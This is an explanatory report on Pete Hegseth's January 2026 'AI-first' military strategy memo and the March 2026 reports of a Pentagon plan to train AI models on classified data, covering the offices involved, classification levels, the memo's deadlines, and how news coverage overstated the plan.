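# Hegseth's AI-first military strategy and the plan to train AI models on classified data

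## What are the "AI-first" strategy and training on classified data?

The "AI-first" strategy is a programme to build artificial intelligence into every part of the US military, from office paperwork to battle planning. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, ordered it on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum titled "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" (the January memo). Becoming AI-first "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows", Hegseth wrote in a passage reprinted in *DOW To Become an 'AI-First' Warfighting Force*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. He wanted the armed forces to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first drew them up.

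Training on classified data is a separate proposal that became public two months later. On 17 March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The companies' models could already read such data but could not be trained on it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* linked the plan to Hegseth's memo.

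### The people and offices

Hegseth is a former Army National Guard officer and Fox News presenter. The Senate confirmed him in January 2025 by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Federal law gives the secretary authority over the whole Department, subject to the president, so an order like the January memo binds the Army, Navy and Air Force as well as the civilian offices. Such an order cannot override a statute. Hegseth still held the post on 30 September 2026, when he spoke at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) includes a photograph of the address.

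Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, runs the technology side. He is under secretary for research and engineering and the Department's chief technology officer, as Ma (2026) noted in Fortune. In a companion memorandum issued the same day as the January memo, Hegseth made the holder of Michael's office the Department's only chief technology officer and abolished three coordinating committees, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. Michael also often speaks publicly for the Department about its dealings with AI companies.

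The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is under Michael, is responsible for carrying out most of the January memo. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered the office's creation in December 2021 to succeed an AI centre that dated from 2018. The office writes policy on data and AI, works to remove obstacles to their use inside the Department, builds shared computing services, and spreads tools that have worked in one place to others.

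The CDAO at first reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved it under the research and engineering office, which the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the older AI centre, thought the move signalled to the forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters of the move argued that it would bring research and deployment together. Five months later Hegseth made the CDAO central to his strategy, which fits poorly with Shanahan's reading, although the office still reports through Michael.

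Cameron Stanley heads the office. Its most widely used product is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 and gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. A senior official told a conference that about 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

### Department of War or Department of Defense?

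The legal name is still the Department of Defense. President Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title on 5 September 2025 in Executive Order 14347, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The order permits the new title in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and documents that are not statutes. References in law to the Department of Defense and its secretary "shall remain controlling until changed subsequently by the law". Trump also asked for a recommendation within 60 days on how to make the change permanent.

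Only Congress can do that. Its first opportunity was the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026, but the final version left the name unchanged, according to AlterNet's *House defense bill ignores Trump's 'Department of War' name change*. On 22 July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 to pass a version of the next year's bill that would rename the Department, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has advanced its own bill with a similar clause, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. On 26 October 2026 Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, was still urging lawmakers to keep the renaming in the final text and send it to the president.

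The word "restoring" slightly simplifies the history. Congress set up a War Department in 1789, but it became the Department of the Army in 1947. Today's Department grew out of a new organisation, the National Military Establishment, which was renamed the Department of Defense in 1949. In practice, Department of Defense (DOD) and Department of War (DOW) refer to the same institution. The Congressional Research Service still uses the statutory name, Department of Defense, and its July 2026 briefing on the defence bill, *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), mentions the newer title only as a secondary designation.

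### Inference, retrieval, fine-tuning and training

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. A program combines the weights with whatever a user types or uploads to calculate a response. "Using", "training" and "giving data to" a model sound alike in news reports, but they differ in whether they change the weights.

The military already uses AI for work like identifying vehicles in a satellite photograph of an airfield. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which searches satellite images, drone footage and other data for people and objects of interest. In March 2026, Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

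The analyst's simplest option is to give the photograph to a finished model and ask her question, which is called inference. Software turns the picture and the question into numbers, runs them through the model's weights and produces the answer piece by piece, feeding each piece back in before it calculates the next. The weights don't change, so if a colleague opens a new session an hour later, the model retains nothing of the photograph, although the surrounding computer system may have kept a log. If the vehicles are a rare type of missile launcher that was missing from the model's training data, the answer may be little better than a guess based on things that look similar.

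Retrieval adds a search before that step. A separate program searches a store of documents and finds, say, last month's report on the same airfield, which identified six fuel trucks at the same hangar. It places the relevant pages in the model's input along with the photograph. Many such programs convert every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those for the question. The model can now use the report in its answer. The model's weights have still not changed, and if someone removes the report from the store, later searches will not find it.

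Training does change the weights. Engineers might collect 50,000 old satellite photographs in which analysts have already identified the vehicles. The model produces an answer for each one, and a formula measures the error, usually known as the loss. The training program then works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

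where L is the loss, w is the weight, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over batch after batch of photographs. If the training works, the analyst can later show the model a launcher in a picture it has never processed before and get the right name, with no report attached. No folder inside the model holds the old photographs. Their influence is spread across the weights, and anyone who copies the weights copies that influence too.

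Companies build a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available at a given time, by starting with random weights and training on enormous collections of text and images. In fine-tuning, engineers train the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as the 50,000 photographs. They may adjust all the weights, or freeze the original ones and train a small additional set that works alongside them. In both cases, the analyst then puts her questions to an altered model.

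By March 2026 the military was already using AI models to process classified data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* repeats MIT Technology Review's example of models analysing targets in Iran. The new step under discussion was training companies' models on classified data.

### Classification levels, compartments and Impact Levels

The US government classifies information by how much harm its release could do. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 defined three levels. Information is confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Controlled unclassified information falls below these levels, but officials still may not share it freely.

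A security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level, but they also need a reason connected with their official work, a rule known as need-to-know. The analyst in the example may hold a top secret clearance and study airfields, yet have no right to open a colleague's file on submarines, even if that file is only secret.

Some information is further restricted to compartments, which are bodies of secrets open only to people the government has specifically admitted. Officials use compartments above all to protect intelligence sources and methods. One long-standing example, Talent Keyhole, covers intelligence from reconnaissance satellites. So the analyst might be allowed to read a report that names the vehicles on the airfield but not one that explains how sharp the satellite's camera is. Special access programmes apply similar restrictions to particular weapons,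 technologies and operations. "Classified data" therefore consists of many separate collections, each with its own list of permitted readers.

Classified data is also kept on separate computer systems. Secret material travels on a network called SIPR and top secret material on one called JWICS. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September 2026 that the Department would spread frontier models to both networks and into special access programmes, as Harper reported. A data centre that handles such material needs accreditation. To grant it, a responsible official reviews the centre's physical security, staff and connections to other systems, and formally accepts the remaining risk for a stated level of data. An ordinary commercial data centre lacks that approval, however good its security, so a company could not train a model on secret photographs by sending them to the machines that run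 its public chatbot.

In cloud computing, an organisation rents or shares computers instead of running its own. The Department grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, and Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information. GenAI.mil opened at Level 5, according to the CDAO, so it was not approved for secret data, which requires Level 6. Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An Impact Level describes a computing system and the data it may hold, so an analyst still needs the right clearance, need-to-know and compartment access to see a particular document on that system.

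### Timeline

- July 2025: The Department makes agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their models, according to the Brennan Center.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issues the January memo, together with two others on data and innovation.
- February 2026: The administration designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refuses to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Toh and Mullins recount.
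- 17 March 2026: MIT Technology Review reports the training plan.
- 1 May 2026: The Department announces agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, Breaking Defense reports.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security agencies.
- 10 September 2026: Michael tells reporters that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic's models on classified systems is complete, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
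- 7 October 2026: News breaks of a trial in which the Department will use AI to help manage its classification of documents, the subject of DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

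## What did the March 2026 reports say, and how did they link the plan to the strategy?

The training plan became public through a single article by James O'Donnell in MIT Technology Review. Engadget, The Decoder and others repeated his report without quoting any new source on the plan, so their coverage of it depends on the few people he spoke to.

### Who told O'Donnell what

O'Donnell relied on a US defence official, two people "familiar with how such operations work", and Aalok Mehta, the only source he named. The official spoke on background, so O'Donnell could print the information and describe the official's job in general terms, but could not give a name. Readers therefore can't tell whether the official worked in the CDAO, which would be well placed to know about the plan, or in an office with only second-hand knowledge of it. The Pentagon did not comment before publication.

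O'Donnell's central claim was that the Pentagon "is discussing plans to set up secure environments" for the training. He gave no source in that sentence, as excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, but the headline credited the defence official.

The official also said the Pentagon planned the training because it expected models to become more accurate and effective at certain tasks. According to The Decoder, the official said the Pentagon first wanted to test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. Satellite imagery is convenient for this test because companies openly sell images that resemble some of the government's own. It is less similar to an informant's report or an intercepted phone call, so a good result would not show how much a model could learn from other kinds of secrets.

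The two unnamed people described the physical arrangement. Training would take place in a secure data centre accredited for classified government projects, where engineers would pair a copy of a model with classified data. The training would change only that copy, not the company's public model. O'Donnell described the two people as knowing how "such operations" work, which may mean only that they knew how classified computing projects usually run. They may not have known about this particular plan.

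The official also told O'Donnell that the Department would still own the data, and that company staff with the right clearance might see it in rare cases. Owning the data does not determine who controls the trained weights, which carry the data's influence. Company staff were already moving closer to classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government. An engineer could do that job without seeing the training data, so the promise is compatible with the official's statement that access would be rare.

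Mehta works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and earlier led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. His main worry was that a model shared across the Department could reveal secrets to personnel not authorized to see them. He was assessing the plan as an outside expert, so his remarks don't confirm that it existed, and O'Donnell's report relied on one anonymous official for that claim.

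O'Donnell called the official's comments the first indication that makers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could train them directly on classified data. The Decoder added that previous contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. That claim looks too broad, because Anthropic promised the Department "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data" when it announced its July 2025 contract. Anthropic did not say the data would be classified, so its announcement does not contradict O'Donnell's narrower claim.

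### How the story hardened in the retelling

Some of the wording was more definite than "discussing", the verb in the first sentence of MIT Technology Review's article. That article's own headline said the Pentagon was "planning". Engadget wrote that the Pentagon "is making plans", but added the cautions "if true" and "if the initiative pushes through". The Decoder opened by saying that the Department "is working to set up" the secure environments, then returned to "discussing" a paragraph later. Officials can discuss a secure environment before they have a site, a budget or a willing company, whereas "working to set up" one suggests that somebody has started.

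None of these outlets wrote that companies "will" train on classified data. The larger errors came from details that some retellings added. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models raises new security* (2026), an AI-generated article published under an invented byline, listed among its key points that OpenAI and xAI "have secured agreements to participate". Their agreements were for inference, or running the models, not training. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI's deal lets the military use its model, Grok, on those systems, and O'Donnell described both companies' deals as agreements to operate their models in classified settings.

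The same key point also said "Anthropic has refused", which suggested that the company had turned down an invitation to train on classified data. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as The Daily Perspective correctly explained further down. A reader who stopped at the summary would have thought that two participants had signed on and one had refused, when the plan was still under discussion.

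The newsletter ScatterAI (2026) treated "classified training access" as part of an industrial policy for AI that Washington was already building. Engadget made a smaller error in reporting Mehta's view of the risk. He had said that there would be "very little risk" of secrets reaching the open internet if the Pentagon set the system up right. Engadget left out the condition and the remaining risk, and told readers that the danger was not that the information could go public.

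### Did the January memo lead to the plan?

O'Donnell mentioned Hegseth's strategy twice. Near the top, he wrote that the news came amid high demand for more powerful models. The Pentagon had just made its agreements with OpenAI and xAI, it was carrying out its "AI-first" agenda, and the conflict with Iran was escalating. Later, he wrote that the January memo had spurred the Pentagon to bring in more AI. Alongside this point, The Daily Perspective repeats the uses of ranking lists of targets, recommending which to strike first, and drafting contracts and reports. A finished model can do all of these by inference, without training on secret data.

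Engadget linked the plan to the strategy more directly, writing that it "wouldn't come as a surprise" given the aim of becoming AI-first. This was the outlet's own judgement. Nobody O'Donnell quoted or cited told him that the memo had ordered classified training or that the plan was part of carrying it out.

The link could mean that the memo caused the plan, that it permits a plan that began elsewhere, or that both belong to the same push for military AI. Some of these readings are much better supported than others.

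Good evidence that the memo led to the training plan would be an internal order that cites the memo, or an account from someone who took part in the discussions. The public knows only that the memo came out in January and a news report followed in March. In the six pages that the Department of War (2026) issued, Hegseth never mentions letting companies train their models on classified data, although he is specific about much else, such as wanting vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. But he refers to special initiatives in a classified annex, so the public text doesn't rule out a secret order.

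The bigger difficulty is that the Department was interested in adapting companies' models well before January. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes documents, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, from the Department's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies. All four contracts include the hope of "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned on the Department's data in the same round of contracts, six months before Hegseth signed his memo.

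These contracts show that the Department and the companies meant to adapt frontier models to military work before the memo existed, but it is unknown whether anyone then had secret training data in mind. "Refinement" could mean that soldiers try a model and complain about its faults, and the company fixes them in the next version without using secret data. When the CDAO (2025) announced the awards, it emphasised commercial products and "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out multi-step tasks. It did not mention training on classified data.

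Weak evidence also points to an earlier origin. TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), an unofficial summary of an interview from 9 December 2025, reports that Michael pointed to decades of satellite imagery and sensor data that the Department could use to train models to spot anomalies. Much of that archive is presumably classified, so if the summary is accurate, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology was discussing something close to the training plan a month before the memo. But the summary also wrongly places the new Gemini service on "classified networks", when GenAI.mil opened without approval for secret data, so it is a poor guide to Michael's exact words about training.

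The memo may still have sped things up, because Hegseth's order for the whole Department to hurry could have turned an idea that had been around since 2025 into a serious discussion. But the other developments O'Donnell mentioned could explain the timing equally well. The Pentagon was at war with Iran, and it was bringing OpenAI and xAI onto its classified systems after its break with Anthropic, which was a natural time to ask what else the new suppliers might do there.

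The text gives more support to reading the memo as permission. Hegseth told the CDAO to "further unlock our data for AI exploitation" and authorised it to direct the release of any Department data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines". An official who already wanted to try training AI models on classified data could cite those lines in support.

At least one outlet had interpreted the data orders in a similar way before anyone reported the plan. In January 2026, two months before O'Donnell's article, Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) said that the memo directed the Department's components to make their data "centrally available for AI training and analysis". But "training" was Defense One's word. Hegseth wrote "exploitation", which is broad enough to cover a search program that finds old reports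 for an analyst. Defense One also did not specify whose models would be trained or whether the data would include classified data.

The Department of War memo is no clearer about who may use the data. Hegseth complained that the Department's data advantage is worthless if "our developers and operators" can't exploit it. Those developers could include cleared OpenAI engineers, or they could be only military programmers, with no company involved. The wording is compatible with the training plan but doesn't establish that Hegseth had it in mind.

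The public evidence best supports reading the memo as context, partly because that is the weakest claim. It requires only that the strategy and the plan grew out of the same ambitions, which Michael described on the record at a microelectronics conference in February 2026. He divided the Department's uses of AI into office work, intelligence and warfighting, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*. For intelligence, he imagined enabling an analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images to review a million.

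Training on secret images might help with that, if the model learned to recognise equipment that never appears in public photographs. A finished model could also do some of the sorting without further training. Michael did not say which he had in mind, and DefenseScoop's account of his remarks contains nothing about training on classified data. A month before O'Donnell's article, the Pentagon's technology chief publicly described a job that such training might help with, but he did not present it as something Hegseth had ordered.

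## What does the strategy commit the Department to do?

Hegseth's January orders vary in how binding they are. Some name an office and a deadline, but others call for more money, talent or speed without giving an amount or a date, so no one could show that the Department had failed to carry them out.

### What "AI-first" asks of an office

Being AI-first means redesigning a job as if today's AI had always existed, not just adding AI to it. For example, a request for spare parts might need approval from five clerks in turn. Adding AI could mean giving each clerk a chatbot that summarises the request, but all five would still have to approve it. An AI-first office might have software check the stock, price and budget together, and one person approve the request. Hegseth wanted the same rethinking of tactics and battle plans, but he gave no worked example.

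Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this view treats AI like electricity, which many different systems need. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, that the Pentagon tends to set up standalone programmes for new technologies, with central offices to oversee them. He said he would watch whether it could now avoid "creating AI programs" and instead create programmes that use AI. Hegseth's plan makes that harder because it begins with seven AI projects that a central office supports.

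Hegseth set out four "lines of effort", to borrow a term from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026):

- experiment with leading American models across the Department, and reward people who rethink old methods
- find and remove bureaucratic barriers
- concentrate investment where the United States already has an edge, including computing, private capital and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations
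- run the seven Pace-Setting Projects, which cover warfighting, intelligence and office work.

Each project has a single leader, who must demonstrate progress every month. Hegseth also wanted the rest of the Department to copy the projects. The CDAO must share the data, computing and tools they produce, and every command and agency must choose at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The Foreign Policy Research Institute saw this required copying as the part of the strategy that could turn a few pilots into change across the whole institution.

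### Which orders have dates?

The Department of War memo gives its deadlines in days or months. Counted from 9 January 2026, they fall as follows.

| Order | Who must carry it out | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at least three projects to follow the Pace-Setting Projects | Every military department, combatant command, defence agency and field activity | 8 February |
| Send current data catalogues to the CDAO | Military departments and other components | 8 February |
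| Set up ways to use intelligence data | Under secretary for intelligence and security | 8 February |
| Appoint an AI integration lead | Each service chief and combatant commander | 8 February |
| Submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff | Each component | 10 March |
| Approve, reject or change those plans | Under secretary for personnel and readiness | 9 April at the latest |
| Establish benchmarks for model "objectivity" | CDAO | 9 April |
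| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 8 July |
| Hold first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects | Project leaders, with the users who will take the tools over | 9 July |

Most of the early deadlines require a list, a plan or a name, so a command could meet them without putting any AI to use. The first deadline for a working demonstration is 9 July, but Hegseth set no standard for it to meet.

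A senior official on the Joint Staff must send Hegseth a progress report every quarter, and anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. The memo sets no deadline for some other orders, such as the one telling the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deploy their tools. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that, in a speech at SpaceX on 12 January, Hegseth gave the office 30 days to do this, so the memo doesn't include every deadline he set.

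The wording shows fairly well which passages are orders. Hegseth usually wrote "I direct" to assign a task and "we must" or "I expect" to describe an attitude. But he also threatened consequences in some passages that set no deadline. For example, the Department's director of cost assessment will review the funding of any military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI.

One office in the table, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with the mission of enabling an "SI-First" military (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who still runs the office, announced that its existing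 programmes would continue.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of each public release. He wrote that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He also made meeting this deadline "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company that delivers updates slowly could lose a contract to a faster one.

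In the order, Hegseth called for new models at "all echelons" but didn't specify which networks that includes. A company might get a model onto GenAI.mil's unclassified service within a month but take far longer to get it onto a secret network. He also didn't say whether the Department needs the newest model from every leading company or only from some.

The main obstacle is the authorisation to operate, which software needs before it can run on a military network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), written by a Navy engineering officer for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. At that rate, a new model would arrive two to five months after Hegseth's deadline, and its developer might have released a successor by then. The Army has a further difficulty because approval for its office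 network doesn't extend to equipment in the field.

Hegseth's answer was "reciprocity", under which one part of the Department accepts an approval that another has given. That would save time on security reviews. Testing is a separate problem, because each service decides how much evidence it needs. Courtney gives the example of AI that predicts when an aircraft engine will need repair. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

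Approving a platform once and then changing the models on it may be more practical. Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could work this way, with security officials approving the portal and its protections so that a new model would not need a full authorisation of its own. This may help less when a supplier is joining for the first time. Hegseth announced on 12 January that xAI's Grok would go live on GenAI.mil later that month, but the Department did not announce its arrival until 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

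Courtney also proposed sorting AI by risk. Office chatbots would go through 72 hours of automated checks, and tools such as aids for intelligence analysts would get a 15-day review. Weapons and targeting systems would still need full testing, with no fixed time limit. The proposal was designed to save the 30-day rule, but it would not guarantee that these systems meet it.

### What can the Barrier Removal Board waive?

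Michael's office must set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are mostly the Department's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress. The board can refer other obstacles to more senior officials for a quick decision. In his SpaceX speech, Hegseth called the group a "SWAT team" and said it could take problems to the deputy secretary.

A Department manual on testing AI requires the government to test a model on data that the contractor did not use in training, because a model can score well on examples it has already processed and then fail on new ones. The board could presumably waive that rule for an urgent project, but not the requirement in the fiscal 2026 defence law that the Department write a cybersecurity policy for AI. It will sometimes be hard to tell which rules the board can waive, since some of the Department's rules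 exist to carry out a law.

It's also unclear how hostile Hegseth was to testing. He wanted to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, authorisations, testing, contracting and hiring. Taken literally, that means removing whatever delays tests while keeping the tests. But he ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", as if tests and approvals were obstacles too. His companion memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), supports the literal reading because it associates the AI strategy with "continuous test and evaluation".

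Courtney objected that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He wanted a standing process that would approve most models without an appeal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute supported the board but recommended that every waiver come with continuing checks and a record that auditors can follow, which Hegseth did not require. Without them, problems that a project skipped at the start could make it fail later, when the forces depend on it.

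### Replaceable parts, usage figures and money

Hegseth told programme managers to insist on modular systems when they buy AI. The parts of such a system connect through documented interfaces, so another company can replace one part without help from the main contractor. For instance, a different firm should be able to install a better AI model in a command centre's mapping software. The 30-day rule depends on this, because the Department can't keep up with new releases if the original builder has to rework the system each time.

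Companies may resist, because the documents that help a rival connect its product can also reveal how their own product works. Holland & Knight advised contractors to plan how to allow the necessary connections while protecting their trade secrets. Older contracts are another limit, because some restrict software to a particular programme or group of users. Courtney points out that Hegseth's order does not change those contracts, so lawyers may have to review them one by one.

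Modular design should make the military less dependent on any single supplier, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that the 30-day rule could deepen the military's reliance on a small number of frontier companies. Both could happen, because the Department might find it easy to switch between models and still have only a few companies to choose from.

The CDAO must also measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions. Hegseth wanted the Department to rely mainly on these figures when deciding which systems to give more money and which to drop, an approach he compared to a market. But use is much easier to measure than effect. A chatbot that thousands of people use every day to tidy their emails would have higher usage figures than a program that helps a dozen analysts spot missile launches. Hegseth did not explain how to weigh the two measures against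 each other. Clark raised the related question of how the military would know that an AI system's results were accurate enough to base decisions on.

The memo contains no budget figure. Hegseth pointed to existing AI funds and to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending law of 2025. He also mentioned greater flexibility to use a "Joint Acceleration Reserve", which he described only as a budget withhold. Presumably leaders hold this money back from other budgets to spend on urgent work.

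He was equally general about computing. He promised "substantial resources", partnerships with companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centres. The Department would also support and use the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for AI in science. At SpaceX he added that Trump had directed the government to build data centres on military land. Classified training would need secure data centres, but Hegseth described them as computing power for fighting forces and developers in general.

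### What legal force does the memo have?

An officer who ignored the memo would be disobeying the secretary and could lose a post or a budget. But the memo doesn't directly bind AI companies, which Hegseth can influence only through the Department's purchasing terms. He also can't create new funding, because Congress controls spending. A later secretary could cancel the strategy with another memo.

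Congress had set its own rules three weeks earlier. The defence law for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gave the Department 180 days to write a policy on AI cybersecurity that covers threats such as tampering and data leaks. It also required the Department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. That team's framework, including testing procedures and principles for ethical use, is due by June 2027. Courtney notes that this is too late for the Pace-Setting Projects, whose first demonstrations were due 11 months earlier.

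Courtney also thought the strategy needed a formal Department instruction, a standing regulation that sets out procedures. The memo requires contracting officers to demand modular systems but doesn't specify which documents to request or how to check them. He estimated that the Department could write such an instruction within 90 days.

Hegseth also ordered faster work on the "special initiatives" in the strategy's classified annexes. The CDAO is to rank them by speed and impact alongside the public projects that follow the first seven. The published list is therefore incomplete, and the public does not know how many initiatives it omits or whether they have deadlines.

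### The companion memo on innovation offices

The companion memo also put Michael in charge of a group of research and technology offices that had accumulated under several administrations. Hegseth gave three of them distinct jobs. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for commercial products the military can use, the research agency DARPA develops technology that only the military needs, and the Strategic Capabilities Office finds new ways to fight with existing equipment. Each military department had 90 days to explain how its laboratories would fit into this division of work.

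The memo also illustrates the limits on Hegseth's power. By law, the Defense Innovation Unit reports to the secretary and the Strategic Capabilities Office to the deputy secretary. Hegseth acknowledged that only Congress can change this, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. He instead placed both offices under Michael's "overall supervision." On paper, they can still bypass Michael and go to Hegseth or his deputy, though neither is likely to welcome it.

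Mike Brown, who used to run the Defense Innovation Unit, supported the change because the number of offices had become confusing. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the plan looked good on paper but that he expected friction over who does what. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, agreed and looked forward to officials writing code instead of org charts.

### What changed from the 2023 strategy?

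The Department already wanted to adopt AI quickly before Hegseth arrived. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, issued its previous plan, the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced a 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. The 2023 strategy called for deployment "measured in hours or days, not months or years", treated all of the Department's data as a shared resource, and made removing policy barriers one of its goals. Defense One also saw continuity in the push for commercial AI.

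The plans differ more in their methods. Hicks's planners drew a pyramid of needs with good data at the bottom, analytics in the middle and "Responsible AI" at the top, meaning AI that follows the Department's ethical principles. They hoped to build consensus among the services and left each part of the Department in charge of the data it produced. Tools that did well in "rigorous testing" would get a clear path to wider use.

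Hegseth relied more on orders than on consensus. He named projects, offices and dates, and added the 30-day model rule and the Barrier Removal Board. He made wider adoption depend mainly on usage and mission impact, whereas earlier planners had made it depend on testing. He kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but redefined it in his SpaceX speech as truthful AI that the Department uses securely and within the law. Defense One noted that the memo does not mention ethics.

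That omission did not repeal the earlier principles. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring existing AI policies into line with the memo but did not withdraw any of them by name. Understaffing may have weakened the principles as much as the change of language did. The office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to a finding by Congress's auditors reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

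### Is speed worth it, and are the deadlines realistic?

"Speed defines victory in the AI era", Michael said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues for speed in more detail. It sees the contest with China as a race to adopt AI, which will be won by the side that first gets useful tools to ordinary units and learns from using them. It says China's government can direct commercial technology into its armed forces, while the Pentagon has been good at inventing technology but poor at spreading it, and so needs deadlines and pressure to copy what works.

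The diagnosis of the Pentagon is plausible, and Courtney's figures on approvals support it. The evidence on China is weaker. The Institute cited a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The notices show a market built around state-owned companies and research institutes, with a growing number of less traditional suppliers. But the Institute's argument is about use, and contract notices don't show how soon soldiers use what the military buys or whether it works.

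In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), both of the National Defense University, accepted that AI can make operations faster and more effective, but they were concerned that speed can also make an organisation less patient with careful evaluation. Hegseth had already decided that moving too slowly was the greater danger. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* was harsher, objecting that he gave no detailed guidance on the laws of armed conflict, oversight by Congress or coordination with allies. Those laws apply whether or not a memo repeats them, but staff have to work out how to comply with them at a much faster pace.

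Some of the deadlines look easy to meet, such as the one for appointing an AI integration lead, which a headquarters can do in an afternoon. The benchmarks for objectivity, due within 90 days, are much harder. Testing whether a model gives the correct range of a missile is simple, but a commander may ask whether an adversary is preparing to attack or bluffing, and experts with the same intelligence can disagree about that. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* argued that objectivity is far harder to define and measure than Hegseth's order implies, especially for judgements about an adversary's intentions or which targets to put first.

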